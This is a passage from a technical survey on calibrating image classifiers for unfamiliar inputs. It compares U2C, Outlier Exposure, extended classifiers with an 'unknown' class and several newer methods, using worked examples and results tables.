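2. Fit a nonlinear function τ that turns the novelty score into an extra logit, by minimising the negative log-likelihood on the relabelled photographs.
3. For a new input, apply one softmax to the K scaled logits and τ(u(x)) together.

If zₖ are the scaled logits, the probability of "unknown" is

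q(x) = exp(τ(u(x))) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K) + exp(τ(u(x))))

For the photograph with logits 2 and 0, adding a logit of 1 for the unknown class changes the output from (0.88, 0.12) to (0.67, 0.09, 0.24). Other values of the added logit give the following results.

| Unknown logit | Cow | Camel | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.47 |
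| 4 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.87 |

Cow stays about 7.4 times as likely as camel in every row because the extra logit reduces each species' probability by the same proportion, as in the ideal output. The loss is now finite for every label. With an unknown logit of 1, it is 0.41 for cow, 2.41 for camel and 1.41 for unknown.

Unlike in an ordinary softmax, the overall level of the known-class logits now matters. If the unknown class has a logit of 1, its probability is about 0.00001 when the known classes have logits of 12 and 10, but 0.24 when they have logits of 2 and 0.

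Taking the logarithm of the odds makes the structure clearer:

log odds of unknown = τ(u(x)) − log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The earlier correction for a new out-of-domain share multiplies the odds, so here it only adds a constant to the extra logit. Moving from π = 0.25 to π = 0.05 subtracts 1.85 from that logit, which lowers the probability in the example from 0.24 to 0.05. U2C has the right form for this correction, but the fit would also have to make the right-hand side equal the correct log odds, and U2C's training data contain no out-of-domain inputs.

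### The four regions

Reject-or-classify rejects an input x when u(x) ≥ θ. U2C rejects it when τ(u(x)) is at least the largest scaled logit. Together, the two conditions divide the inputs into four regions.

| Region | Reject-or-classify | U2C | Typical input |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Answers | Answers | Low novelty and a large logit |
| B | Answers | Rejects | Low to moderate novelty, but no large logit |
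| C | Rejects | Answers | High novelty and a still larger logit |
| D | Rejects | Rejects | High novelty and no large logit |

The rules make the same decision in A and D, so any difference in their error rates comes from B and C. Let e_B and e_C be the network's error rates on in-domain inputs in those regions. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz prove a lemma that, after rearrangement, gives the error of reject-or-classify minus the error of U2C:

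on out-of-domain data: P_out(B) − P_out(C)

on in-domain data: P_in(C) · (1 − e_C) − P_in(B) · (1 − e_B)

Positive values favour U2C. The first line holds because every accepted out-of-domain input is an error, and only reject-or-classify accepts those in B, while only U2C accepts those in C. The second line counts the correct answers that U2C recovers in C and subtracts those it throws away in B. (The published proof swaps B and C in its out-of-domain step, but the lemma itself is correct.)

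Here is an invented case with 900 animals and 100 other objects.

| Region | Animals | Animals the network gets right | Other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 20 | 12 | 15 |
| C | 30 | 27 | 10 |

U2C recovers 27 correct answers in C and loses 12 in B, a net gain of 15. It also rejects the 15 objects in B and accepts the 10 in C, a net gain of 5, so it makes 20 fewer errors in total than reject-or-classify. With 40 objects in C instead of 10, it would make 10 more.

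Region C is dangerous because the input is unlike the training data, but the network is so confident that U2C assigns it to a known class despite its high novelty score. The ReLU networks described earlier can behave this way on extreme inputs, because their logits grow without limit. If τ(u(x)) grows more slowly than the largest logit, U2C will classify an input that reject-or-classify would have rejected. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz note that in binary linear classification, region C stays bounded if the novelty score grows faster than the logits. The same may not be true of deep networks.

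*Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) addresses the same problem, that high confidence in a class does not mean there is enough evidence to accept it. Its method, EGUR-A, separately checks whether the input has the local evidence expected of the predicted class and measures how much evidence remains unexplained. It sets the weights for these two checks without data from unknown classes.

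A second pair of lemmas covers calibration error, which softer outputs can lower or raise. For an out-of-domain input in region A, U2C lowers the error in the example from 0.88 to 0.67, but in region D it raises the error from 0 to 1 − q. For in-domain inputs in D, the error falls from 1 to q. For in-domain inputs in A, the error can fall or rise, because lowering the species probabilities reduces the error of an overconfident softmax but increases that of a calibrated one.

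### Results on ImageNet

Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz split the ImageNet validation set in half. They fitted the temperature, the threshold and τ on one half and tested on the other. Three further sets contain known classes under covariate shift: ImageNet-v2 (newly collected photographs), ImageNet-C (corrupted photographs) and ImageNet-R (artistic renditions). NINCO and SSB-Hard are near out-of-domain sets, and iNaturalist, Texture and OpenImage-O are far ones.

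The four novelty scores tested were MaxLogit, the Mahalanobis distance, ASH and KNN. The first two also appeared in the earlier NINCO comparison. MaxLogit is the largest logit with its sign reversed. ASH sets most of the network's feature values to zero and the rest to a constant. KNN averages the distances in feature space to the k nearest validation inputs.

The table gives the ECE in percent for a 50-layer network, ResNet-50, first with reject-or-classify and then with U2C.

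| Test set | MaxLogit | ASH | Mahalanobis | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, test half | 6.2 → 5.6 | 6.6 → 6.0 | 21.4 → 19.8 | 7.3 → 6.5 |
| ImageNet-v2 | 14.5 → 14.4 | 13.5 → 13.3 | 35.9 → 34.4 | 12.0 → 12.0 |
| ImageNet-C | 48.0 → 47.6 | 52.2 → 52.0 | 67.4 → 67.2 | 55.0 → 56.6 |
| ImageNet-R | 56.3 → 55.3 | 53.1 → 53.1 | 74.9 → 74.9 | 54.5 → 57.4 |
| NINCO | 40.3 → 37.0 | 35.4 → 33.0 | 18.6 → 17.1 | 35.1 → 31.0 |
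| SSB-Hard | 51.8 → 49.4 | 50.3 → 48.7 | 33.1 → 32.2 | 49.9 → 48.2 |
| iNaturalist | 22.6 → 17.3 | 8.9 → 7.6 | 7.3 → 5.3 | 19.6 → 14.6 |
| Texture | 29.8 → 25.7 | 11.1 → 10.4 | 14.6 → 11.9 | 6.0 → 4.8 |
| OpenImage-O | 28.6 → 23.6 | 17.5 → 15.1 | 11.1 → 9.1 | 21.9 → 17.5 |

U2C raised the ECE in only two of the 36 comparisons, both with KNN on shifted images. But the improvements are small compared with the remaining errors. An ECE of 37.0% on NINCO is still very poor, although a perfect classifier for a mixture would also have some error on a purely out-of-domain set.

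The error rates, also in percent, are more mixed. On the out-of-domain sets, the error rate is the share of inputs that the rule accepts.

| Test set | MaxLogit | ASH | Mahalanobis | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, test half | 25.2 → 25.4 | 25.8 → 25.8 | 34.1 → 33.6 | 27.4 → 27.1 |
| ImageNet-C | 67.7 → 68.2 | 69.7 → 69.9 | 77.1 → 77.3 | 72.7 → 73.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 79.8 → 80.2 | 78.7 → 79.0 | 87.4 → 87.4 | 81.4 → 82.1 |
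| NINCO | 77.2 → 75.0 | 67.6 → 66.2 | 30.8 → 30.4 | 73.3 → 68.2 |
| SSB-Hard | 84.8 → 83.1 | 83.2 → 82.1 | 47.2 → 47.2 | 87.1 → 85.1 |
| iNaturalist | 51.8 → 48.3 | 15.9 → 15.7 | 16.5 → 14.3 | 58.5 → 51.1 |
| Texture | 52.9 → 50.0 | 16.3 → 16.6 | 28.0 → 24.9 | 10.5 → 9.3 |

Across the nine test sets, U2C raised the error rate in 11 of 36 comparisons, ten of them on photographs of known classes. This is probably because U2C rejects slightly more inputs, which lowers the error rate on out-of-domain sets but raises it on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R.

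With MaxLogit, reject-or-classify could have made the same decisions as U2C by using a different threshold, because both rules depend only on the largest logit. As this logit grows, the novelty score falls, so if τ rises with novelty, the extra logit falls too. U2C therefore switches from rejecting to answering at a single value of the largest logit, as reject-or-classify does. It lowers error on NINCO from 77.2% to 75.0% and raises in-domain error by 0.2 points, as a slightly stricter threshold would.

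KNN provides better evidence for U2C. With U2C, its error fell by 5.1 points on NINCO and by 0.3 points in-domain. A stricter threshold could not have lowered the in-domain error, since rejecting an animal is always a mistake, so the softmax must have improved the choice of which inputs to reject.

Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz give no error bars because their procedure involves no randomness once the split is fixed. The test photographs are still a sample, though, and an error rate of 25% on 25,000 photographs has a standard error of about 0.27 percentage points. Comparing two rules on the same photographs is more precise than that, but a change of 0.2 points is still weak evidence that the rules differ.

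### The Mahalanobis gap

Reject-or-classify with the Mahalanobis score had an error of 24.9% and an ECE of 7.7% on the validation half of ImageNet, but an error of 34.1% and an ECE of 21.4% on the test half. The two halves come from the same source, and MaxLogit's errors on them were 25.1% and 25.2%.

The network is the same for all four scores, so the extra 9.2 points must come from rejecting photographs it would have classified correctly. The rule therefore rejected at least 14% of the test half, although its threshold was meant to reject 5%. The extra rejections partly explain why the Mahalanobis score looks so strong on NINCO.

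The paper doesn't explain the gap. One plausible cause is that the same photographs were used to compute the class means and covariances and to set the threshold. Those photographs would lie unusually close to the means, making the threshold too low for new photographs. This overfitting should be worse with longer feature vectors, and the gap was smaller for a vision transformer, ViT-B-16, whose feature vectors are shorter than ResNet-50's (19.8% against 22.1%). U2C can't correct the problem, because it fits τ to the same misleading scores. Using one set of photographs to build the novelty score and another to choose θ and τ would avoid the problem.

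### The linear variant and other networks

Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz also tried U2C with a linear τ to show that the nonlinear version matters, but the ECEs on ResNet-50 are more mixed.

| Test set and novelty score | Reject-or-classify | Nonlinear U2C | Linear U2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet test half, MaxLogit | 6.2 | 5.6 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet-C, MaxLogit | 48.0 | 47.6 | 21.8 |
| NINCO, MaxLogit | 40.3 | 37.0 | 31.8 |
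| NINCO, KNN | 35.1 | 31.0 | 20.6 |
| iNaturalist, MaxLogit | 22.6 | 17.3 | 32.2 |
| iNaturalist, ASH | 8.9 | 7.6 | 29.7 |
| iNaturalist, Mahalanobis | 7.3 | 5.3 | 1.0 |

The linear variant had a lower ECE than the nonlinear one for every novelty score on every in-domain, covariate-shifted and near set. But it did badly on some far sets, especially with ASH. With that score, its error on iNaturalist rose from 15.9% to 50.3%, so it accepted half of the images that should have been easiest to reject. The nonlinear variant is safer, but a developer who mostly expects near out-of-domain inputs might prefer the linear one.

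Results for the deeper ResNet-152 were similar to those for ResNet-50. With MaxLogit, U2C lowered the ECE on NINCO from 39.8% to 36.4%. On ViT-B-16, U2C lowered it from 54.1% to 51.1%. This transformer had a lower in-domain error than ResNet-50 (20.3% against 25.2%), but its mean confidence when it wrongly accepted a NINCO image was higher (0.73 against 0.52). ASH failed almost completely on the transformer, accepting more than 90% of the images in every out-of-domain set, and U2C made this slightly worse on SSB-Hard.

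### Is the result jointly calibrated?

Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz state that U2C's probabilities are well calibrated jointly over the K+1 classes. There are two reasons to doubt this: U2C learns what "unknown" means only from labels on in-domain photographs, and the published tables contain no result for a mixture of in-domain and out-of-domain data.

A photograph gets the training label "unknown" when its novelty score is in the top 5%, though it may show a known class, such as a cow from an odd angle. The fitted probability therefore estimates how likely an input is to belong to that top 5%, which may or may not resemble objects outside the known classes, such as screwdrivers.

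The score u(x) alone determines whether a training photograph is in the tail, so there is no uncertainty to estimate. The training loss approaches its lowest value as the extra logit becomes very negative below θ and very positive above it, which turns the output into reject-or-classify. Even a linear τ can approach this by becoming very steep. The intermediate probabilities must therefore come from limits on the fit, such as a restricted shape for τ or an optimiser that stops early. This may be why nonlinear U2C stays so close to reject-or-classify in the tables, while the less flexible linear version departs further from it.

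One can also work out which mixtures could suit the fitted probabilities. If τ includes an adjustable constant, minimising the loss makes the average of q on the validation photographs equal to the share labelled "unknown", which is 5%. Suppose this average also holds for new in-domain inputs. The earlier equation for the means of q then requires

mean of q on out-of-domain data = 1 − 0.05 · (1 − π) / π

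| π | Required mean of q on out-of-domain data |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | Impossible (below zero) |
| 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 0.85 |
| 0.50 | 0.95 |

If the out-of-domain share π is below 4.8%, the classifier cannot be jointly calibrated with any out-of-domain source. Each source also sets an upper limit on π. With MaxLogit on ResNet-50, U2C rejects 25% of NINCO. On the other 75%, "unknown" is not the most probable label, so its probability q is below 0.5. The mean of q on NINCO is then at most 0.25 + 0.75 · 0.5 = 0.625, which rules out any π above about 12%. U2C could therefore be jointly calibrated on ImageNet and NINCO only if π lay between roughly 5% and 12%, and even then the condition on the means would not be sufficient. Choosing the 95th percentile thus involves an assumption about π.

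The separate ECEs don't determine whether U2C lowers the mixture's ECE either. For ImageNet and NINCO with MaxLogit at π = 0.1, U2C lowers the upper limit on the mixture's ECE from the earlier 9.6% to 8.7%, but the true ECE could still be higher with U2C.

A developer with no out-of-domain data needs a substitute, and U2C's use of unusual in-domain inputs is sensible. A less confident output is also better than false certainty. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz even suggest relabelling confident in-domain mistakes as "unknown" when abstaining is less hazardous than misclassifying. That might give a useful warning, but "unknown" would then mean "do not trust this answer" rather than "none of the K classes".

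U2C appears to have no independent replication or direct critique, so all of its results come from the original paper. A recent criticism of novelty scores affects it, however, because it takes u(x) as given. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) point out that the best decision strategy for out-of-distribution detection does not coincide with the scores commonly used for epistemic uncertainty. A nonlinear τ can rescale a score, but it cannot separate two inputs that have the same score and the same logits.

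### Methods from 2026 with an unknown output

Several newer methods also add an output for "unknown" or fit a calibration step to uncertainty. They differ mainly in the data they need, which largely determines what the extra probability means.

**In-domain labels only.** *Socrates Loss* trains a K+1 classifier without any outliers. For a training input with correct species y, let p_y be the probability of that species and q the probability of "unknown". The loss is

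−(1 − p_y)^γ · (t · log p_y + β · (1 − t) · log q)

The first factor reduces the weight of easy inputs. The target t is a running average that includes the network's own predictions for the correct species, so it stays low for inputs the network keeps getting wrong. The penalty β is the largest probability of a wrong species minus q, or zero if q is larger. If the network assigns 0.5 to the correct label, cow, 0.3 to camel and 0.2 to unknown, β is 0.1, and the loss pushes q up until it exceeds the probability of camel.

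*Socrates Loss* (Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the unknown class receives higher confidence when the network is wrong. The method aims to improve in-domain calibration, and the paper reports a better trade-off between accuracy and calibration on four datasets. High confidence in "unknown" indicates an animal that is difficult to classify. The network learns nothing from the training data about inputs for which every species label is wrong.

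*C²T-OpenMax* (2026) identifies Wi-Fi devices by their radio signals and builds on OpenMax, a method from 2016. For each known class, OpenMax fits a Weibull distribution to the largest distances between training examples and the class's mean logit vector. If a test input is unusually far from that mean, OpenMax moves part of its score for the class to "unknown". For example, if cow has a score of 5 and OpenMax moves 60% of it, cow's score drops to 2 and "unknown" gains 3.

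Like U2C, this method learns from the tails of known classes. It also rejects inputs whose best known-class score is below a threshold, which the developer chooses by measuring accuracy on known devices. If rejections count as errors, raising the threshold can never increase this accuracy, so the criterion favours rejection only if the developer also sets how much accuracy they are willing to lose.

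*JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) also needs only in-domain labels. The joint calibration in its title refers to calibrating aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty together in an ensemble of networks, rather than calibrating on in-domain and out-of-domain data together. The method uses two constants. One is a temperature for every member, and the other stretches the members' logits away from their mean. Suppose two members give cow and camel the logits (3, 0) and (1, 0). Their average confidence in cow is 0.84, and stretching the disagreement by a factor of 3 lowers it to 0.63. If both members gave (2, 0), it would stay at 0.88.

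This can correct a classifier that is underconfident on familiar inputs and overconfident on unfamiliar ones, which a single temperature can't do. But the output still has only K probabilities, none of them for "unknown", and the developer chooses both constants on in-domain data.

**Generated outliers.** In *Network Inversion for Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Suhail, Shaik and colleagues (2026) add a "garbage" class and first fill it with random noise. After each round of training, they generate images that the network would assign to each class. Early in training these images look like nonsense, so the researchers add them to the garbage class for the next round.

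A network trained this way on CIFAR-10 classified 85.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. It assigned 97.8% of handwritten digits, 95.7% of clothing images and 88.2% of house numbers to the garbage class. All three kinds of image are far from the training data, and the results don't include calibration error. The training loss weights classes differently to compensate for their unequal sizes. This changes the share of unknowns reflected in the probabilities, so the developer would have to correct for the weights before using the probabilities on a real mixture of known and unknown inputs.

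**Real outliers.** A plain K+1 classifier trained on real images from other classes did better than more elaborate methods in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues, 2026), which combined five training methods with five ways of scoring the output. Methods that train the network to produce smaller features for outliers worked well on small images, but could fall below the baseline on ImageNet when the training outliers resembled the known classes. The K+1 classifier avoided this failure. The study measured accuracy and separation, but not whether a probability of 0.9 for the extra class is right 90% of the time.

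*Don't Collapse Your Features* trains a small calibration head instead of a whole classifier. The head needs in-domain validation images, house-number images and noise, and each batch contains equal numbers of in-domain and out-of-domain images. The training targets are 0.05 for in-domain images and 0.95 for the others. If P is the true probability of "unknown" given the head's inputs, the best output under these targets is

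0.05 + 0.9 · P

Even a perfectly trained head would therefore output 0.05 for an input that is certainly in-domain. A developer can undo this by subtracting 0.05 and dividing by 0.9, and can then correct the odds from the 50% training share to the expected π. An output of 0.5 becomes 0.1 when π is 0.1. The paper reports AUROC for this method but no calibration error.

**A stated share and an assumed density.** The closest of these methods to the ideal formula is MPRisk, by Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2026), in *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition*. It suits tasks such as face recognition, where a network maps each image to a point z on a sphere and compares it with K known people. Each known person has a bell-shaped density around a central point, and unknown people are spread evenly over the sphere. With β for the assumed share of unknowns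 and S for the sphere's surface area, Bayes' rule gives

P(unknown | z) = (β / S) / (β / S + ((1 − β) / K) · Σₖ p(z | k))

This makes both assumptions, the share β and the even spread, explicit. The even spread is doubtful because strangers' faces probably lie closer to other faces than to empty parts of the sphere.

Like the ideal formula, this one can fail under covariate shift, giving a badly corrupted photograph of a known person a probability of "unknown" close to 1. Erlygin and colleagues add a penalty for rejecting an image when the network's estimate of z is very imprecise, as it tends to be for poor images. Their score is a weighted sum of this penalty and the probabilities of three kinds of error, with the four weights tuned on a validation set. The score ranks decisions by risk but is no longer a probability. An optional last step converts it into the probability that the decision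 is wrong, rather than the probability that the person is unknown.

Correcting the odds for a new π requires the share of unknowns on which the original probabilities are based, and these methods supply it in very different ways.

| Method | Data or assumptions behind "unknown" | Share of unknowns in the fit |
|---|---|---|
| U2C | Relabelled in-domain validation inputs | 5%, none of them out-of-domain |
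| Socrates Loss | In-domain training labels | None |
| C²T-OpenMax | Distances within known classes | None |
| Garbage class | Noise and generated images | Depends on the number of images and the loss weights |
| Plain K+1 classifier | Real images from other classes | Depends on the training set |
| Calibration head | House numbers and noise | 50% |
| MPRisk | An even spread over the sphere | β, stated by the developer |

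## Training and calibrating with examples of unfamiliar data

Examples of unfamiliar data can help when used to train the network, or when used only to fit a correction, such as a temperature, after training. Either way, developers are limited to the outliers they have, which will seldom match those that appear in use.

### Outlier Exposure

The best-known training method is Outlier Exposure, by Hendrycks and colleagues. It keeps the ordinary K outputs and adds a second term to the loss:

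(mean of −log p_y over in-domain inputs) + λ · (mean of −(1/K) · Σₖ log pₖ over outliers)

The first term is the usual negative log-likelihood. The second is lowest when the classifier gives an outlier a probability of 1/K for every class. The screwdriver, with logits of −3, −6 and −7, has a confidence of 0.94 and a second term of 2.40. A uniform output would lower that term to 1.10, so training pushes the confidence down towards 0.33.

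The loss comes from *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* by Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), who trained a second network to generate the outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues instead used real outliers, which for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web images, after they removed the images that also appear in the CIFAR datasets. They fine-tuned a trained network for ten more passes with λ = 0.5 and tested it on outliers from other datasets. On CIFAR-10, the average AUROC over eight kinds of unfamiliar input rose from 89.3% to 97.8%, while the classification error rose only slightly, from 5.16% to 5.27%.

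Hendrycks and colleagues were among the first to measure calibration on a mixture. For this test, they used held-out training images to fit one temperature to the original network and another to the exposed copy. The table gives the root-mean-square calibration error, in percent, with a fitted temperature for every network.

| Known classes | Original | Original, rescaled | Outlier Exposure | Outlier Exposure, rescaled |
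|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (10) | 22.3 | 20.8 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 19.4 | 17.8 | 9.3 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | 14.7 | 14.4 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200) | 12.0 | 11.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

Outlier Exposure cut the error by more than 40% on every dataset. The soft F1 score also rose, from 39.9% to 69.7% on CIFAR-10, so the network's low confidence was more concentrated on its wrong answers than before.

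The share π in this test is unclear. The paper describes a mixture with equal numbers of in-domain and out-of-domain inputs, or π = 0.5. A ten-class softmax gives every outlier a confidence of at least 0.1, so on such a mixture a network with correct in-domain confidence would have a mean-absolute error of at least 5%. The exposed house-number network has a reported error of 2.4%. Either it was underconfident by about five points on house numbers, even after temperature scaling, or the mixture contained fewer outliers. The paper's detection tests used one outlier for every five in-domain inputs, which would lower the minimum error to 1.7%, so the calibration results may describe π = 0.17 instead.

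The "rescaled" columns use the earlier formula that maps a confidence of 1/K to zero. Rescaling does little for the original networks, whose confidence on outliers is usually far above 1/K. After Outlier Exposure, the confidence on many outliers is close to 1/K, and rescaling moves it close to zero. With 100 or 200 classes, 1/K is 0.01 or less, so rescaling has almost no benefit.

Rescaling also changes the confidence on familiar inputs. With three species, a calibrated 0.67 becomes 0.50, which is too low if the photograph is certainly in-domain. The lower errors in the table come from tests where rescaling helped on outliers more than it hurt on familiar inputs, which might not be true with few outliers.

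### Which outliers to train on

Whether the method works can depend on the choice of training outliers. Lee and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with images of house numbers as outliers. With the threshold set to accept 95% of in-domain images, the share of house numbers it rejected rose from 13.7% to 99.8%. On two collections of ordinary photographs that it had not seen in training, the share rejected fell from 13.6% to 9.9% and from 14.0% to 10.5%. When they instead trained a house-number network with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers, it rejected at least 99.9% of every kind of outlier tested.

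House numbers look alike, so a network can learn to recognise them without learning much about other images. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the diversity of the outliers mattered more than their number. When they used CIFAR-100 classes as outliers for a CIFAR-10 network, the area under the precision-recall curve was 78.5% with ten classes, 85.1% with thirty and 85.3% with fifty. Adding noise to in-domain images was a poor substitute for real outliers, because the network learned to spot the noise.

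Even the large web collection helped little with near out-of-domain data. A CIFAR-100 network's AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images rose only from 75.4% to 75.7% after exposure. For a network trained on 365 scene categories, the AUROC for detecting 69 new categories rose from 61.5% to 63.1%. The averages in the paper are much better because they include noise, textures and other far outliers.

### What each kind of training estimates

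The developer can label every training outlier K+1 and train an extended classifier in the usual way, instead of training for a uniform output on outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues derived the best possible output under each loss. With an unknown class, that output is exactly the ideal K+1 output for the mixture.

A real network would output these probabilities in deployment only if several conditions held. The training outliers must follow the same distribution as the deployed ones, and the loss must weight outliers and in-domain inputs in the ratio π / (1 − π). The network must also be flexible enough, have enough data and reach the minimum of the loss. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that convergence to that minimum can be infinitely slow. The formula is undefined in regions where neither source produces inputs.

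The odds correction can repair a wrong weight, but there is no such repair for outliers from the wrong source.

Under the same conditions, the best output for Outlier Exposure is the mixture derived earlier, in which every species gets an equal part of P(unknown | x). This matches the in-domain probabilities only when the photograph is certainly in-domain or every species is equally likely. The weight λ implies an out-of-domain share π, through λ = π / (1 − π). The value of 0.5 used for images corresponds to π = 1/3, which is neither of the two shares the calibration test might have had.

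One can sometimes recover all K+1 probabilities from these K outputs. If at least one species is impossible for a photograph, its output is just its share of the unknown probability, P(unknown | x) / K. With ten species and a lowest output of 0.05, the probability of "unknown" is then 10 · 0.05 = 0.5, and subtracting 0.05 from every output gives the species probabilities. This requires the smallest output to be accurate. With 1,000 classes, an error of 0.0005 in that output would change the calculated probability of "unknown" by 0.5.

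Rescaling the confidence gives the right result in the special case where the species would be certain if the photograph were known to be in-domain. The best output under Outlier Exposure then has a confidence of 1 − P(unknown | x) + P(unknown | x) / K, and the rescaling formula turns this into 1 − P(unknown | x), the correct confidence on the mixture.

If no species can be ruled out, the K outputs can't show whether the input is unfamiliar. Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that names the country that issued a one-euro coin from a photograph of one side. The common side has the same design in every country, so the correct output for it is 1/K for each country. If the training outliers are poker chips, Outlier Exposure teaches the network to give the same output for them. An extended classifier can give "unknown" a probability near 0 for the coin and near 1 for the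 chip.

### The case for and against an unknown class

Early detection experiments favoured the uniform target, although the extended classifier looks like the natural choice for joint calibration. Hendrycks and colleagues reported that outliers also improved classifiers with a reject class, but that these still detected unfamiliar inputs less well than K-class networks. They gave no figures for this comparison.

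In *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) argued for using the unknown class when all the training outliers lie close to the in-domain data. They started from the proof that, far from the data, a ReLU network gives the class with the steepest slope a probability near 1.

The output stays uncertain far from the data only if at least two classes tie for the steepest slope in every direction, and outliers near the boundary do not enforce such ties. An extra "unknown" class removes the need for them. Its logit only has to have the steepest slope in every direction, and high confidence in that class far from the data is then correct. Vernekar and colleagues could not prove that training would produce this solution, so they tested it on artificial data.

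One experiment used two known classes, clustered around the points (−10, 0) and (10, 0), with training outliers close to the clusters. The test points covered a square from −50 to 50 on both axes. The network trained to give uniform predictions on outliers was highly confident that many distant points belonged to a known class, while the network trained with an extra class for unknown data rejected them. When the training outliers covered the whole square, both networks worked and neither was clearly better.

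The two findings are compatible because Hendrycks and colleagues used a broad collection of outliers. Vernekar and colleagues add that Lee and colleagues also tried a reject class and found it worse, possibly because the generated outliers covered the boundary poorly.

Later comparisons found only small differences overall. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained both kinds of network with the same design and schedule, using OpenImages photographs as outliers. The table gives the percentage of out-of-domain images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-domain images, so lower is better. The near source is CIFAR-100 for the CIFAR-10 networks and CIFAR-10 for the CIFAR-100 networks.

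| Network and score | Average over unseen sources | Near source | New images from the training source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary confidence | 53.0 | 60.4 | 63.7 |
| CIFAR-10, Outlier Exposure | 15.2 | 54.1 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, probability of "unknown" | 18.8 | 72.0 | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10, largest species probability | 16.5 | 55.2 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary confidence | 67.6 | 80.6 | 80.8 |
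| CIFAR-100, Outlier Exposure | 35.0 | 84.6 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-100, probability of "unknown" | 31.1 | 93.9 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-100, largest species probability | 33.3 | 84.5 | 1.3 |

The last two rows for each dataset come from the same extended classifier. Its "unknown" probability identified new OpenImages photographs almost perfectly, but on the near source it did worse than the confidence of a network trained without outliers. At this threshold, the CIFAR-100 network accepted 93.9% of images from new classes and 95% of images from known ones, so its "unknown" probability hardly distinguished them. Recalibrating that probability alone could not help, since any increasing function of it leaves the images in the same order.

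The largest species probability is a better score on near data because it also falls when the network is unsure of the species. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend it as the safest option when the outliers that will appear in deployment are unknown. It ranks inputs well, but a user who wants to know whether an input belongs to any known species still needs the "unknown" probability.

*AOE* by Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compares Outlier Exposure with a method that adds an outlier class, using near and far outliers for each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The extra-class method had the higher AUROC in five of the six cases, by 0.02 to 2.3 points. Its accuracy on known classes was almost a point lower on the two CIFAR datasets and half a point higher on the ImageNet subset. These results and the good results of plain K+1 classifiers in the study by van den Bergh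 and colleagues make the 2018 finding look less like a general rule. But none of these later comparisons measured calibration, where the extra class should have its clearest advantage.

### Labels for outliers

The main proposal of Wan and colleagues concerns the uniform label given to outliers. If the known classes are cat, dog and truck, a school bus used as an outlier resembles a truck much more than a cat. A uniform label trains the network to ignore this resemblance, an effect they call over-softening.

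They support the objection with a bound on the gap in average confidence between in-domain and out-of-domain inputs. Reducing the difference between an outlier's two largest logits raises the bound at first, but reducing it too far lowers the bound again. Because the bound is only an upper limit, a lower value does not prove that uniform labels separate the inputs less well, and the experiments are better evidence.

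Their method, Adaptive Confidence Outlier Exposure (AOE), divides the network's own logits for an outlier by a temperature T and uses the softmax of the result as the label. Suppose the school bus has logits of 4 for truck and 1 each for cat and dog. The network then outputs probabilities of 0.91, 0.05 and 0.05. With T = 4.5, the label is 0.49, 0.25 and 0.25, where Outlier Exposure would use 0.33 for each. The network learns T during training, within a range from 1 to 10, and another loss term draws the labels towards uniform.

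The table gives the percentage of out-of-domain images accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-domain ones.

| Known classes | Near, uniform labels | Near, AOE | Far, uniform labels | Far, AOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8 | 17.4 | 13.1 | 10.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.7 | 30.1 | 54.8 | 46.1 |
| ImageNet-200 | 52.6 | 50.8 | 35.2 | 33.1 |

The gains are consistent but mostly small. Much of the benefit may come from avoiding the uniform extreme, because a fixed T of 4.5 did almost as well on far outliers for CIFAR-10 (11.4%) and CIFAR-100 (46.3%). However, the CIFAR-100 result varied a lot between runs.

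AOE's labels are worse for calibration than uniform ones. Every known class is wrong for the school bus, so a confidence of 0.49 in "truck" is further from the truth than 0.33. An extra class lets the output reflect the resemblance to a truck without this problem. The output could be 0.05 for truck, 0.025 each for cat and dog, and 0.90 for "unknown". For networks with an outlier class, Wan and colleagues describe a version of AOE that softens only the K known logits. They report detection and accuracy for their methods, but not calibration error.

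### Adding outliers when fitting a temperature

Outliers can also help after training with a different problem, calibration under covariate shift. Roschewitz and colleagues compared methods for this in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, which covers eight tasks and 420 models. The shifts include mammograms from different scanners, tissue slides with different stains, wildlife photographs from different places, and drawings instead of photographs.

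The researchers added images of textures with uniform labels to the calibration set, about one for every ten in-domain images. They used the same textures for every task, including the medical ones.

A hypothetical example shows why this could work. Suppose a network classifies images into two species, its logits differ by 2 on every image, and it is right on 85 of 100 in-domain images. The fitted temperature is 1.15, which gives a confidence of 0.85. Now add ten textures whose logits also differ by 2, each with a label of one half for each species. The best confidence becomes (85 + 5) / 110 = 0.82, and the temperature rises to 1.33.

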